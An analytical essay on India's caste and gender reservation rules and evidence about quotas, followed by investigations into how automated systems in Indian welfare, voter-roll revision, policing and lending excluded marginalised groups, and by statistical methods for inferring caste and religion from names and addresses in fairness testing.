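All these models assume that each applicant's score is correct. Suppose an exam, or a program that marks it, gives the SC woman in the four-post example 68 when she deserves 80. The general woman with 70 now takes the open place, the SC man keeps the SC post and the SC woman gets no post. The employer still meets all four of Sönmez and Yenmez's conditions.

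American disparate-impact law is more useful on this point because it lets a court ask whether a test measures anything the job requires. Duke Power's tests would go unchallenged under the Indian allocation rule. A public body that ranks applicants by algorithm therefore needs to check at least whether the scores mean the same thing for each group and whether officials applied the reservation rules to them correctly.

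The rules also require a fixed number of places. A bank that lends to everyone above a cut-off has no set number of loans to divide, and a facial recognition system has nothing to allocate. Private employers and lenders are mostly outside both the reservation system and the constitution's equality articles. They could adopt quotas voluntarily, but they would have to choose each group's share themselves.

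The standard model also ignores whether applicants prefer an open or a reserved seat. Indian authorities ask applicants to rank institutions and assume that the type of seat does not matter to them. Aygün and Turhan (2020), in *Designing Direct Matching Mechanisms for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action*, describe people who do care, including an SC applicant who ranked second in the country and applied as a general candidate. Others may prefer a reserved seat because it comes with a scholarship or a fee waiver. Aygün and Turhan propose letting applicants rank each combination of institution and seat type, so that they can express a preference without hiding their caste category.

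### Objections to quotas, and the evidence

One objection to quotas is that they disadvantage individuals for a history they did not cause. In the four-post example, the general-category man who scored 86 loses a job he would have won on scores alone. The usual reply is that treating everyone alike preserves the advantages some people start with. The Supreme Court took this substantive view of equality in the Kerala clerks' case. In Indra Sawhney, the Court also limited reservations for backward classes to 50% of posts, which reduces the burden on other applicants as a group but does not help the man who scored 86.

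Critics also say that quotas lower the quality of public services and universities. Any such loss depends partly on how well authorities design the rule. With no reservations, the four people hired would have an average score of 87.25. The average is 85.75 under the lawful rule and was 83.25 under the older one, so the 2020 judgment raised the average score as well as helping the SC woman. Aygün and Turhan point out that richer applicants spend more on private coaching, so exam scores partly reflect wealth.

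Deshpande and Weisskopf (2014), in *Does Affirmative Action Reduce Productivity?*, studied Indian Railways and found no sign that employing a larger share of SC and ST staff reduced productivity. In senior jobs, a larger share was sometimes associated with higher productivity. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot establish that these staff caused the higher productivity, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that quotas seriously harm productivity.

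A related worry is that quotas place students on courses they are not prepared for. *Does Affirmative Action Work?* (Bagde, Epple and Taylor, 2016) examined admissions to more than 200 engineering colleges. Quotas increased attendance among the students they were meant to help, especially at better colleges, and the study found no evidence that those students suffered academically.

*Affirmative Action in Education* (Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan, 2010) found a more mixed result. Attending engineering college through a quota raised lower-caste students' earnings, despite their much lower entrance scores. But the study estimated that the upper-caste students they displaced would have gained almost twice as much. On those figures, the quotas moved opportunities to poorer people and reduced total earnings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a gain to a poorer family should count.

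Another common criticism is that the benefits go to the better-off members of each category. This is most plausible for Other Backward Classes (OBCs), which include some influential landowning castes, as Aygün and Turhan note. Indian law excludes the most prosperous OBC families, known as the creamy layer, from the quotas, and states can now subdivide the Scheduled Castes. The criticism has some force within the categories, but Bertrand and colleagues found that students who entered through the quotas came from poorer backgrounds than the students they displaced.

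Finally, a reserved place can carry a stigma. Aygün and Turhan cite a survey at one Indian Institute of Technology, part of a group of elite engineering colleges, in which 21% of SC and ST students and no general-category students found their fellow students' attitudes hostile. They also cite Gille (2013), who found that among OBC members of similar wealth, those from castes with higher local status were less likely to apply for reserved places in education. The survey doesn't show whether the hostility came from resentment of quotas or from older caste prejudice, which Dalit students might face without any quotas. Gille's finding is better evidence that the label itself puts some people off applying.

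## Interviews and investigations: how AI systems are used in India

India's reservation rules work only if the authority knows who each applicant is and has the right score and category on file. Indian public agencies now use software to help decide who gets subsidised food, who stays on the voter roll and whom the police arrest. Researchers and journalists have documented cases in which this software relied on records that were wrong or belonged to someone else.

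### What 36 experts described

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 people by video for an hour each. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists, six worked in law and public policy, and five studied the social side of science and technology. The rest were two development economists, two sociologists and a journalist. Twenty-four lived in India, nine in the United States, two in Europe and one in Southeast Asia. All had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. The researchers also studied news reports, policy documents and earlier research on systems in India, starting with Aadhaar, the biometric identity number that dates from 2009.

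The study's first finding is that Indian data and models distort the picture of the population. People without internet access are missing from data that companies collect online, and the study put them at half the population, mainly women, rural people and Adivasis. Other people appear under the wrong identity, because women often borrow phones and male heads of households answer surveys on women's behalf. One researcher described women who borrowed and repaid money in the names of male relatives because they expected a credit model to score women lower. A tester who compared repayment by sex would attribute those repayments to men, so any calculation of equalized odds would use incorrect counts for both sexes.

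Models favour the people who leave the most data. Popular lending apps treated borrowers as more creditworthy if they phoned their parents daily, had more than 58 contacts or played car-racing games. Many of the experts thought lenders had middle-class men in mind. A supplier tried to make a Western facial recognition model less biased by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. Police stations in eight states used the retrained model.

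The second finding is that developers apply double standards. Several experts said Indian and foreign companies used Indians as test subjects, gave them poorer products and offered them little help when something went wrong. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Nearly all the experts said the people who build AI are socially distant from the communities it affects, and several described Indian AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes.

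The third finding is that Indian officials, legislators and journalists want AI to succeed and rarely question it. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to rate AI as exciting and mostly good for society. The journalist in the study said the Indian press covered technology as a business and did not ask tough questions of companies or the state. Researchers also struggled to get data. Testers elsewhere can often work out how a secret model behaves from its outputs, but one policy expert pointed out that in India even the outputs may be unavailable.

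Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that localising a model's fairness alone can be "window dressing". Suppose a developer replaces race with caste in a fairness toolkit and adjusts a model until its error rates are equal for every caste. People with no records are still missing from the test, and people the model misjudges still have nobody to complain to. The developer can call the system fair, which may make it harder to challenge. Local tests can still be useful, but the argument implies that a good result on one is weak evidence that the system treats people fairly.

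### How far the interviews can be trusted

The researchers chose people for their expertise and kept interviewing until they heard little that was new. This works well for finding what kinds of problems exist, but it cannot measure how common they are. The paper reports that "many" or "several" respondents made a point, but seldom gives a number. People who have spent decades working with marginalised communities also see more failures than successes.

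The experts mostly spoke on behalf of others. All the interviews were in English, which the participants preferred, but only about one in ten Indians understands English, according to the paper. Most of the evidence about developers' attitudes is also second-hand, although eleven computer scientists took part.

All five authors worked at Google, which sells products in India and has an interest in how people judge those products. This could have made the authors gentler towards the industry or the experts more guarded, but the paper criticizes technology companies harshly, so any softening was probably slight. The authors also disclose that they come from privileged class or caste backgrounds.

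The figure for internet access is out of date. An industry survey by the Internet and Mobile Association of India and Kantar counted 886 million active users in 2024, about three-fifths of the population, and a government survey in early 2025 found that about 86% of households had internet access. But a household can have internet access without everyone in it having a phone, so the study's point about women who share devices still matters.

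Scrutiny has also improved since 2021. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, interviewed eight journalists, researchers, lawyers and campaigners who had investigated such systems. They had used requests under India's Right to Information Act, court files, interviews and surveys of workers. Independent journalists with grants, rather than mainstream news outlets, produced the investigations Rebelo highlights. This fits the earlier complaint about the press.

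### Telangana's welfare matching

Telangana introduced the Samagra Vedika system in 2016, at first to help the Hyderabad police build profiles of people of interest. By 2018 the state was using it in most of its welfare schemes. It searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family is ineligible for subsidised food, such as owning a car or having a government job.

The databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual method, in which the software discards pairs of records that cannot match, scores the similarity of the rest, and groups records that score high enough as the same person. Someone has to choose the cutoff. The software attaches one person's car to someone else if the cutoff is too low, and misses people who do own cars if it is too high. Amnesty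 International argues that a state that has paid for such a system needs to show savings, and so has a reason to tolerate false matches.

Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her subsidised food after software wrongly matched her husband with a car owner. Her husband was a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, and the car owner was named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence. Bee found the car's real owner with help from a charity, and the officials admitted the mistake. They still rejected her, saying that her family earned too much, which the investigation found to be untrue.

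Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The state said the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases and that it had corrected most of those errors. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered officials to check all the cancelled cards through field visits. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 requests for re-verification and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

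The figures show that the state had taken food cards from thousands of families who qualified for them, but they don't measure the software's error rate. The count includes only people who asked for a new check, and officials may have wrongly refused some of them again. Some of the cancellations predate Samagra Vedika, and the Supreme Court's order attributes the cancellations to central government directives without mentioning the software.

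Appeals were slow and did not always restore the food. The state's High Court dismissed the public-interest case in 2021 because the government had lifted the COVID-19 lockdown. In November 2023 the court found another woman, Maher Bee, eligible, but only for a card when the state next issued them. Her application had failed because the system wrongly listed her family as owning a car, which her husband could not have driven because he has a paralysed leg. When the state invited new applications in January 2024, it used the same technology to assess them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

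A group fairness measure might have missed all of this. If the software wrongly cancelled the cards of 5% of eligible families in every caste and religion, the true-positive rates would be equal and the impact ratio among eligible families would be 1, but 50,000 out of a million eligible families would lose their food. Field visits to a random sample of cancelled cards would have revealed the problem without any data on caste or religion.

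The errors may still fall more heavily on some groups, for example if families in one community share names more often. Nobody outside the government has been able to check. Amnesty International spent 2023 preparing to test EntityMatch, the commercial product behind Samagra Vedika, with invented records. One of its three questions was whether the software systematically excluded certain groups, but the software cost too much and the audit never took place. The state had refused journalists' requests for the source code because the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it.

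Telangana plans a "unified card" that would combine each resident's welfare records with data from its 2024 caste survey. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026) reports that the plan includes AI profiling meant to remove the "human interface" from welfare. In July 2026, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, and ASEEM, the charity that helped Bee, asked the state to halt the plan, audit Samagra Vedika and carry out the field checks that the Supreme Court had ordered. The state could finally use the merged data to test for caste gaps, but it could also use the data to profile people by caste, and residents would have to trust the state not to do so.

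### West Bengal's voter rolls

Software can also do harm by failing to link two records of the same person. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a group that studies welfare technology, told Rebelo that many Adivasis have several names with different spellings. The matching is so strict that a one-letter difference between a worker's job card and Aadhaar record can stop their wages from the national rural employment scheme. In Telangana, by contrast, people lost benefits because the matching was too loose. A tester has to know which error hurts people before choosing a fairness measure.

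West Bengal's 2026 revision of its voter rolls made the strict kind of error on a very large scale. The software read scanned voter lists from 2002 and 2004, converted the Bengali text to English and compared it with current records. It flagged a "logical discrepancy" when the spellings differed too much. In Hindustan Times' *Bengal voter revision hit by software errors, EC officials accept*, unnamed Election Commission officials gave examples such as Mohammed/Muhammad, Sheikh/Shekh and Mondal/Mandal. Local officers used to correct such differences on the spot, but in this revision a flag started a longer procedure.

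The software also flagged unusual family relationships, such as a parent less than 15 years older than the voter or more than six children linked to one person. According to Hindustan Times' *Top court flags 'logical discrepancy' in West Bengal voter roll revision*, six million voters were in the "logical discrepancy" category after the draft roll appeared, and 2.71 million of them lost their place on the roll because they did not resolve the discrepancy.

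The Election Commission presented the rules as the same for every community. Alt News, a fact-checking site, digitised nearly 1.3 million voter records from six constituencies and compared the results by religion. Each ratio in the last column is the lower rate divided by the higher one.

| | Muslim voters | Hindu voters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42.2% | 3.5% | 0.08 |
| Not flagged | 57.8% | 96.5% | 0.60 |

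The favourable outcome is not being flagged, so the impact ratio is 0.60, well below the four-fifths threshold. This ratio understates the gap voters experienced, because Muslim voters in these constituencies were about twelve times as likely as Hindu voters to have to defend their place on the roll.

Six constituencies cannot represent the whole state, and Muslims make up 51.7% of the voters in these six. But another comparison also points to the software. In four Kolkata seats, the Sabar Institute found that Muslim names made up a larger share of the flagged voters than Muslims do of the population. Earlier lists of voters whom officials had marked as absent, moved, dead or duplicated showed no such excess, according to Rediff's *Muslim names in LD lists exceed population share in 4 Kolkata seats* (2026). If Muslim voters' records were worse in general, the earlier lists would probably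 have shown an excess too.

The rule about parents' ages may have harmed another group. The Wire found that this flag was more common in districts with larger Scheduled Tribe populations, with a correlation of 0.64. A voter whose mother gave birth to them at 14 would be flagged even if every record was correct. But the correlation is across districts, so it does not prove that the flagged voters were members of Scheduled Tribes.

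A gap in flags also does not show how many flags were wrong. The best evidence comes from the special tribunals that hear appeals. *The missing votes and the politics of electoral deletion* (Sibal, 2026) cites official figures showing that the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals and restored the voter in 91% of them. Kapil Sibal is a lawyer and opposition politician who accuses the Election Commission of misleading the Supreme Court, and the tribunals may have heard the clearest cases first. Even so, a 91% restoration rate is hard to reconcile with a system that mostly flagged ineligible people.

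Most people who appealed were still waiting for a decision. In September the Election Commission told the Supreme Court that there had been 3.8 million appeals, 2.2 million of them from excluded voters (Jain, 2026, *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*). The decisions that Sibal counts are about 2% of that total. On 28 October the Court said that it had allowed the "logical discrepancy" category only as an interim arrangement and had not yet ruled on whether the category was lawful (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*).

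A simple group comparison would have given an early warning here. The Election Commission held every voter's name and could have estimated religion from them before sending any notices. The commission seems to have done little testing. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that officials used the software untested and without written instructions, and that it flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh.

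The case also resembles Nitisha, where the army applied one medical standard to everyone and excluded mainly women. The Election Commission is a public body, so the constitution's equality articles apply to it. A Muslim voter could argue that the spelling rule has a disproportionate effect and deepens an existing disadvantage. The flag rates would be strong evidence of disproportionate effect, which is the first stage of the Nitisha test.

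### Facial recognition and crime prediction in Delhi

Delhi Police spent about 10.3 million rupees (roughly $120,000) on two facial recognition systems for its crime unit. According to tender documents described by the Pulitzer Center, the systems were meant to match missing people with unidentified people and to compare photographs from investigations with criminal records. Police later used facial recognition to find suspects after the riots of February 2020, which killed more than 50 people, most of them Muslims.

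According to Coda Story, the police commissioner said officers had arrested 231 people based on video footage and had identified 137 of them through facial recognition. Sambasivan and colleagues write that police used facial recognition to help arrest over a thousand protesters in January 2020. But the news article they cite describes 1,100 people whom police had identified after a riot, so the commissioner's figure is safer to use for arrests.

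In 2022 Delhi Police disclosed that it treats a similarity score above 80% as a positive match and looks for corroborating evidence when the score is lower. The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* notes that the police gave no reason for choosing 80%, a figure unrelated to the four-fifths rule. A score of 80% also does not mean an 80% chance that the match is correct. If one stranger in 100,000 would score above the threshold, a search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches.

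Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with The Wire, found that police had arrested some people on the basis of a match, without solid supporting evidence or credible witnesses. Police arrested one of them, a man it calls Ali, in March 2020 in a poor part of north-east Delhi, and he spent more than four years in custody before he got bail. Courts can eventually correct a false match, but by then the defendant may have spent as long in custody as he would have if convicted.

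An official defended the facial recognition software by saying that it "does not see faith". This does not rule out unequal results, though it would be a good answer to a claim that somebody had programmed the software to select Muslims. Article 14's *Delhi Riots* cites a police report that 933 of the first 1,753 people arrested (53%) were Muslim. Police data also list 183 acquittals, 75 discharges and 47 convictions. These figures cover all riot arrests, so they cannot isolate the effect of facial recognition.

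An impact ratio would also require a comparison population. A tester could use everyone in Delhi, everyone in the riot areas or everyone the cameras recorded, and each choice would give a different result. Equalized odds would require false-match rates by religion, but little information about the system's accuracy is public. Equal false-match rates would not have helped Ali, though a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone might have.

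Delhi has also used a system called CMAPS for almost a decade to predict where crime will occur. It combines police records, satellite images and emergency calls. *AI Impact Summit 2026*, a February 2026 civil-society report from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes an ethnographic study conducted between 2017 and 2019. The study found that the input data carried historical biases of caste, religion, gender and class, which led to heavier policing of areas where vulnerable groups lived.

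Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 thefts a year, but police patrol one more heavily and record 60 thefts there and 30 in the other. The system predicts twice as much crime in the first, so police send more patrols there and record more thefts the next year. A tester who treats recorded thefts as the truth will find the prediction accurate. Equalized odds fails here because it checks the model against a record that the police helped to create. Demographic parity between areas avoids this problem but would be wrong wherever actual crime rates differ. A survey asking residents about crimes against them would be more useful than either measure. Residents also have no practical way to appeal against a crime map.

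### Trackers on sanitation workers

Cities including Panchkula and Nagpur gave sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, tracking devices with a microphone, camera, GPS and SIM card to monitor their efficiency. Sambasivan and colleagues, citing an earlier published account, report that some women avoided toilets because they feared the camera. Some also avoided sensitive conversations, or waited for the battery to run out before they went home. Critics said the devices gave more power to supervisors from dominant castes. The study describes no procedure for workers to object.

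A fairness test on the tracker's data would compare the tracked workers with one another. It might show that the device scores Dalit and other cleaners equally well, but that result would not address the main complaint, which is that the city tracks its cleaners at all. A tester could instead compare the share of municipal employees in each caste who have to wear a tracker. This would probably show a large gap, but the city could close it by putting cameras on its clerks too. That would be a poor remedy because the women's objection concerns privacy and dignity, and it would stand even if every caste wore the device.

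### Missing rates and missing comparisons

Investigators can show how a particular harm happened, as when they traced Bee's rejection to another man's car. They can also establish that a safeguard was missing. The rural employment scheme records attendance through a phone app and withholds a day's pay from workers who fail to upload two photographs. Buddha asked whether the government had run a pilot of the app and was told it had not. After he asked, officials ran one at a single worksite.

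It is much harder to learn how often such failures occur. Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi investigated a family database in Haryana that had marked living people as dead, which stopped their pensions. The team filed close to a hundred information requests and at first asked for the names of every rejected claimant. Sambhav told Rebelo that they received hundreds of thousands of names and could not visit them all, so they looked for people who had already appeared in local news or court petitions. That was a sensible way to find errors, but it could not produce an error rate, because correct decisions are unlikely to appear in news reports or petitions.

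Surveys of affected people have a similar weakness. The journalist Varsha Bansal investigated reports that Uber's facial recognition was locking Indian drivers out of their accounts. She and two students collected 300 responses in five cities and kept 150 after cleaning the data. Drivers who had been locked out had more reason to respond than other drivers.

These investigations also do not compare the software with the officials it replaced. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, told the Pulitzer Center that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and had led to corruption. Officials had in fact diverted subsidies, and ineligible people had claimed them. But the software has not ended the diversion. Maher Bee says she buys the scheme's rice for ten rupees a kilogram, instead of three, from dealers who siphon it off.

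SQ Masood, the activist who brought the Supreme Court case, says that people could once get an explanation from a local official, but that officials now do not know why the system rejected someone. Both accounts may be true. The state could test whether the software makes fewer mistakes than officials by having each judge the same random sample of families separately, then sending independent inspectors to visit them all. Ranjan says that departments tested samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but the state has not published the data needed to check this.

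### Lenders' checks and the government's approach

In August 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's banking regulator, published a report on responsible AI that included a survey of 612 banks and other financial firms. Only 127 of them, or 21%, were using or developing AI. About a third of those reported checking for bias and fairness, mostly while developing a model and less often once it was in use. The survey indicates roughly how many lenders test their models, but it reveals little about whether any test for caste, because the answers were self-reported and a lender that compared only men and women could truthfully report a bias check.

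The government prefers voluntary measures for AI in general. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 describe AI as a way to spread economic growth and improve health, education and farming. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law given the current risks, and that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". They propose relying on existing laws, industry codes and technical standards, with amendments where officials find gaps. This approach has some merit because detailed rules could soon be out of date in a country where only a fifth of the financial firms surveyed use AI.

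The Center for the Study of Organized Hate argues that this approach leaves minorities exposed. Its February 2026 report covers AI-generated hate against Muslims, police surveillance, welfare exclusion and the voter rolls. The report is openly hostile to the governing party, and because it mostly compiles other people's investigations, it adds few new facts about how often these harms occur. Its legal criticism is stronger. The Guidelines list four statutes that could address discrimination by AI recruitment tools. These cover disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The Center points out that courts would still have to decide whether the employer or the developer was responsible. The statutes also don't close the gaps described earlier for Muslims and for neutral practices that harm Dalits.

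The report also describes a tool that Maharashtra is developing with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay to identify suspected Bangladeshi and Rohingya immigrants from the way they speak. The state's chief minister said the tool was 60% accurate and would reach 100% within months. Linguists doubt this is possible, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali. If police screened 1,000 people, ten of them foreigners, and the tool was right 60% of the time for both foreigners and Indians, it would flag six foreigners and 396 Indians. An overall test might find equal error rates for Hindus and Muslims, but if police mainly screen poor Bengali-speaking Muslims, nearly all the Indians the tool wrongly flags will come from that group.

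People in that position would have to discover that software had flagged them, obtain evidence about how it works and find a court to hear them. The investigators in Telangana and Haryana relied heavily on the Right to Information Act for such evidence. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate warns that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has weakened the Right to Information Act by barring disclosure of "personal information". Officials could use that bar to withhold the individual records needed to check a decision or compare error rates between groups.

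## Statistical studies: measuring caste and religion in Indian data

An Indian lender that wants to compare how it treats different castes usually has no record of anyone's caste. American lenders have a similar problem with race, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask about it except on mortgage applications. Testers there therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses. Indian researchers have tried similar methods for religion and caste. Their software identifies Muslims well but is much less reliable at identifying caste.

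### Estimating a group from a surname and an address

The American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of the people who have each common surname, and the other gives the racial make-up of small areas. For a group g, a surname s and an area a, the formula is

P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) × P(a | g) / sum over all groups h of [P(h | s) × P(a | h)]

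P(g | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(a | g) is the share of the group's members who live in that area.

With only two groups, it is easier to work with odds, which are the probability of membership divided by the probability of non-membership:

new odds = odds from the surname × P(a | member) / P(a | non-member)

Suppose a surname gives a 40% chance that an applicant belongs to a group, so the odds are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If members are nine times as likely as non-members to live in the applicant's area, the odds rise to 6, a probability of 86%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, the odds rise to 0.8, a probability of 44%. The address then adds very little, and the tester is relying almost entirely on the surname.

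The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is risky in India because a jati often has its own surnames and home region. India also lacks the tables the formula needs. It has no official list of surnames by caste, and the census publishes religion only down to the sub-district. Researchers have instead trained software on lists of people whose religion or caste is known.

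### Religion from names

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, used a survey of more than 115,000 rural households in 17 states, in which people stated their own religion. They trained several models to predict religion from patterns of letters in names, and tested them on 17,207 households held out from training. The table gives the results for one of the best models, which used a person's name and that of a parent or spouse. Precision is the share of people assigned to a religion who belong to it. Recall is the share of a religion's members who are assigned to it.

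| Religion | Households tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 14,540 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Muslim | 1,570 | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Sikh | 551 | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Christian | 421 | 89.0% | 69.1% |
| Buddhist | 73 | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| Jain | 52 | 78.1% | 48.1% |

Muslim names are distinctive because most come from Arabic, Persian or Turkish. They often contain F, Q or Z and seldom contain P or V. Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Jain names have common roots, and Christian converts often keep their original names, so most of the model's mistakes are classifying members of smaller religions as Hindu.

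A tester could therefore compare Muslims with everyone else fairly confidently, but a test of Christians would miss about three in ten. Those missed are probably the converts with Hindu names, many of whom come from Dalit families. The Christians included may be better off than those left out.

Accuracy also depends on how much of a name the records contain. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi ran a further test on 20,000 heads of household in rural Uttar Pradesh, whose names averaged nine letters, compared with 16 in the survey. The model identified 81% of Muslims from the head's name alone, and 89% when it also had a relative's name. But the two researchers had decided each person's religion by reading the same names, so the test measures how closely the model's classifications match a human reader's, and a human reader would also misclassify a Muslim with a Hindu-sounding name.

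### Caste from names

Caste is much harder to infer from names. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues, 2022) used the records of about 360,000 candidates who took a national engineering entrance exam between 2009 and 2011. It divided them into two classes, general and reserved, with the reserved class combining Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. The best model classified 73% of names correctly, or 75% when also given the candidate's state. Always guessing the larger class would have been correct about 55% of the time.

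Even the 73% figure may be too high, because the test counted each name once, in the class most of its holders belonged to, and ignored holders who belonged to the other class. The model also cannot distinguish Dalits from Other Backward Classes.

Errors of this size can hide a serious gap. Suppose a bank approves 50% of general applicants and 35% of reserved ones, for an impact ratio of 0.70. The two classes are equally large, and the software puts a quarter of each in the wrong one. The approval rates that the tester sees are

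- labelled general: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 35% = 46.25%
- labelled reserved: 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 50% = 38.75%

The ratio is now 0.84, so the bank passes the four-fifths rule. A tester who knows the error rates can correct for this. Here the labeling errors shrink the gap from 15 percentage points to 7.5, so the tester can double the measured gap. But the correction fails if the errors are related to the outcome. For example, loan officers may treat Dalits with upper-caste-sounding names more kindly, and the software is most likely to misclassify these same people.

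Vahini and colleagues applied a similar model to Koo, an Indian social network, and classified only about 14% of users as reserved. In Pew Research Center's survey, the three reserved categories made up 69% of the population. Koo may really have had that few reserved users. But the model's overall error rate on the exam data was 28%, and if it had misclassified 28% of each class on Koo, it would have labeled at least 28% of users as reserved even if there were none. Its errors on Koo were therefore either rarer than in the exam data or lopsided, with many reserved users counted as general.

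Accuracy can vary by region too. Vahini and colleagues also built models to infer gender, a much easier task. One, trained on national school records, scored about 97 out of 100 on similar records but only 78 on electoral rolls with many voters from the north-east, whose names were scarce in the school data. They could not repeat this check for caste because only the engineering records listed caste.

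*Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) is more ambitious and tries to infer the jatis of politicians and company directors. Its software first selects Hindu names, then extracts the surname according to each state's naming customs, and finally looks for the closest spelling in a database of Indian communities. The first step works well, with a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 98.2%. But the last step can give the wrong jati even when the spelling matches exactly, because one surname can belong to several castes.

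Indian surnames do not always identify a person's caste. In *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors* (Nair, 2026), J. K. Bajaj, a member of a government commission on Other Backward Classes, says that Bhandari and Modi refer to entirely different communities in different regions. Singh is common among Sikhs, Rajputs and many other groups. In Tamil Nadu, many people dropped their caste surnames during the anti-caste movement of the last century and use a father's name or initial instead. A test that infers caste from surnames will miss people who gave up a caste name to avoid discrimination, and they may differ in education or income from those who kept theirs.

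### Mixed postcodes and divided neighbourhoods

An address could make up for some of these weaknesses if it revealed enough about caste. Sambasivan and colleagues list postcodes as a possible proxy, but they write that many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, whereas past segregation left Western postcodes fairly uniform. If they are right, the address factor in the formula will often be closer to 1.2 than to 9.

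Asher, Jha, Adukia, Novosad and colleagues (2026) found in *Residential Segregation and Unequal Access to Local Public Services in India* that Indian cities are highly segregated. They assembled government data from 2011 to 2013 on 1.5 million neighbourhoods, which contain 63% of India's population. Each neighbourhood is a census block of about 500 people. The records gave Scheduled Caste status, and the team inferred who was Muslim from names, with 97% accuracy.

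They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × sum over neighbourhoods i of |mᵢ / M − nᵢ / N|

Here mᵢ and nᵢ are the numbers of members and non-members in neighbourhood i, and M and N are the totals for the city. The index is the share of the group who would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix. In Indian cities it averages 0.59 for Scheduled Castes and 0.52 for Muslims, only slightly lower than for Black Americans. 26% of urban Muslims live in neighbourhoods that are more than 80% Muslim, and 17% of urban Scheduled Caste members live in neighbourhoods that are more than 80% Scheduled Caste.

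The two findings are compatible because the areas differ greatly in size. India has roughly 19,000 postcodes, averaging more than 70,000 people each, or about 150 of these neighbourhoods. For example, a smaller postcode in a city that is 20% Dalit might contain 100 neighbourhoods of 500 people, of which 20 are 60% Dalit and 80 are 10% Dalit. In this example, an applicant's surname gives a 40% chance of being Dalit.

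| What the tester knows about the address | Dalit share of the area | Address factor | Chance that the applicant is Dalit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the postcode | 20% | 1 | 40% |
| It is in one of the 20 neighbourhoods | 60% | 6 | 80% |
| It is in one of the other 80 | 10% | 0.44 | 23% |

Knowing a resident's postcode does not help predict whether they are Dalit, because the postcode has the same Dalit share as the city, but knowing their neighbourhood helps a great deal. The example has a dissimilarity index of 0.5, a little below the averages that Asher and colleagues found, so it does not exaggerate the segregation.

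Their own data show the same effect. When they merged neighbouring blocks into areas closer in size to American census tracts, which have about 4,000 people, Scheduled Caste segregation fell considerably. Muslim segregation fell less, because Muslim neighbourhoods tend to be next to each other while Scheduled Caste ones are scattered. Sambasivan and colleagues are therefore probably right that a postcode reveals little about caste, though it may reveal more about religion.

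A tester cannot easily switch to smaller areas. Asher and colleagues knew which block each household belonged to but not where most of the blocks were. The census sells hand-drawn maps of the blocks for about $2 each, so all 1.5 million would cost about $3 million, and someone would still have to match them to addresses. A lending app that records a phone's location doesn't need these maps, so its model could learn to reject people from Dalit streets, and a tester who has only postcodes might not detect this.

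Location data can also introduce prejudice into software directly. Several experts whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed worried about apps that score how safe an area is for women, because the apps' mostly middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe.

Using data for large areas can even reverse the result of a test. Asher and colleagues found that Indian states, districts and towns with more Scheduled Caste residents tend to have more urban secondary schools per person. Within a town, however, the schools tend to be outside Scheduled Caste neighbourhoods. A tester with only district figures would conclude that the schools favour Scheduled Castes. They also found that an entirely Muslim neighbourhood is half as likely to have a secondary school as a neighbourhood with no Muslims in the same city.

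*Residential Segregation in an Urbanizing India* (Bharathi, Malghan and Rahman, 2026) introduces a data set that classifies about 60 million people into some 700 caste and religious groups. Data this detailed could show how segregated jatis are from one another within the broad legal categories.

### The caste census

A census can provide population shares and neighbourhood figures, but a lender cannot use it to identify which applicants are Dalits. India's last attempt to record every caste, a survey that began in 2011, produced nearly 4.67 million different caste names, compared with 4,147 in the 1931 census, according to The Indian Express' *No drop-down menu, caste census format to be open-ended*. People could give any answer, and officials had no standard list to match it against.

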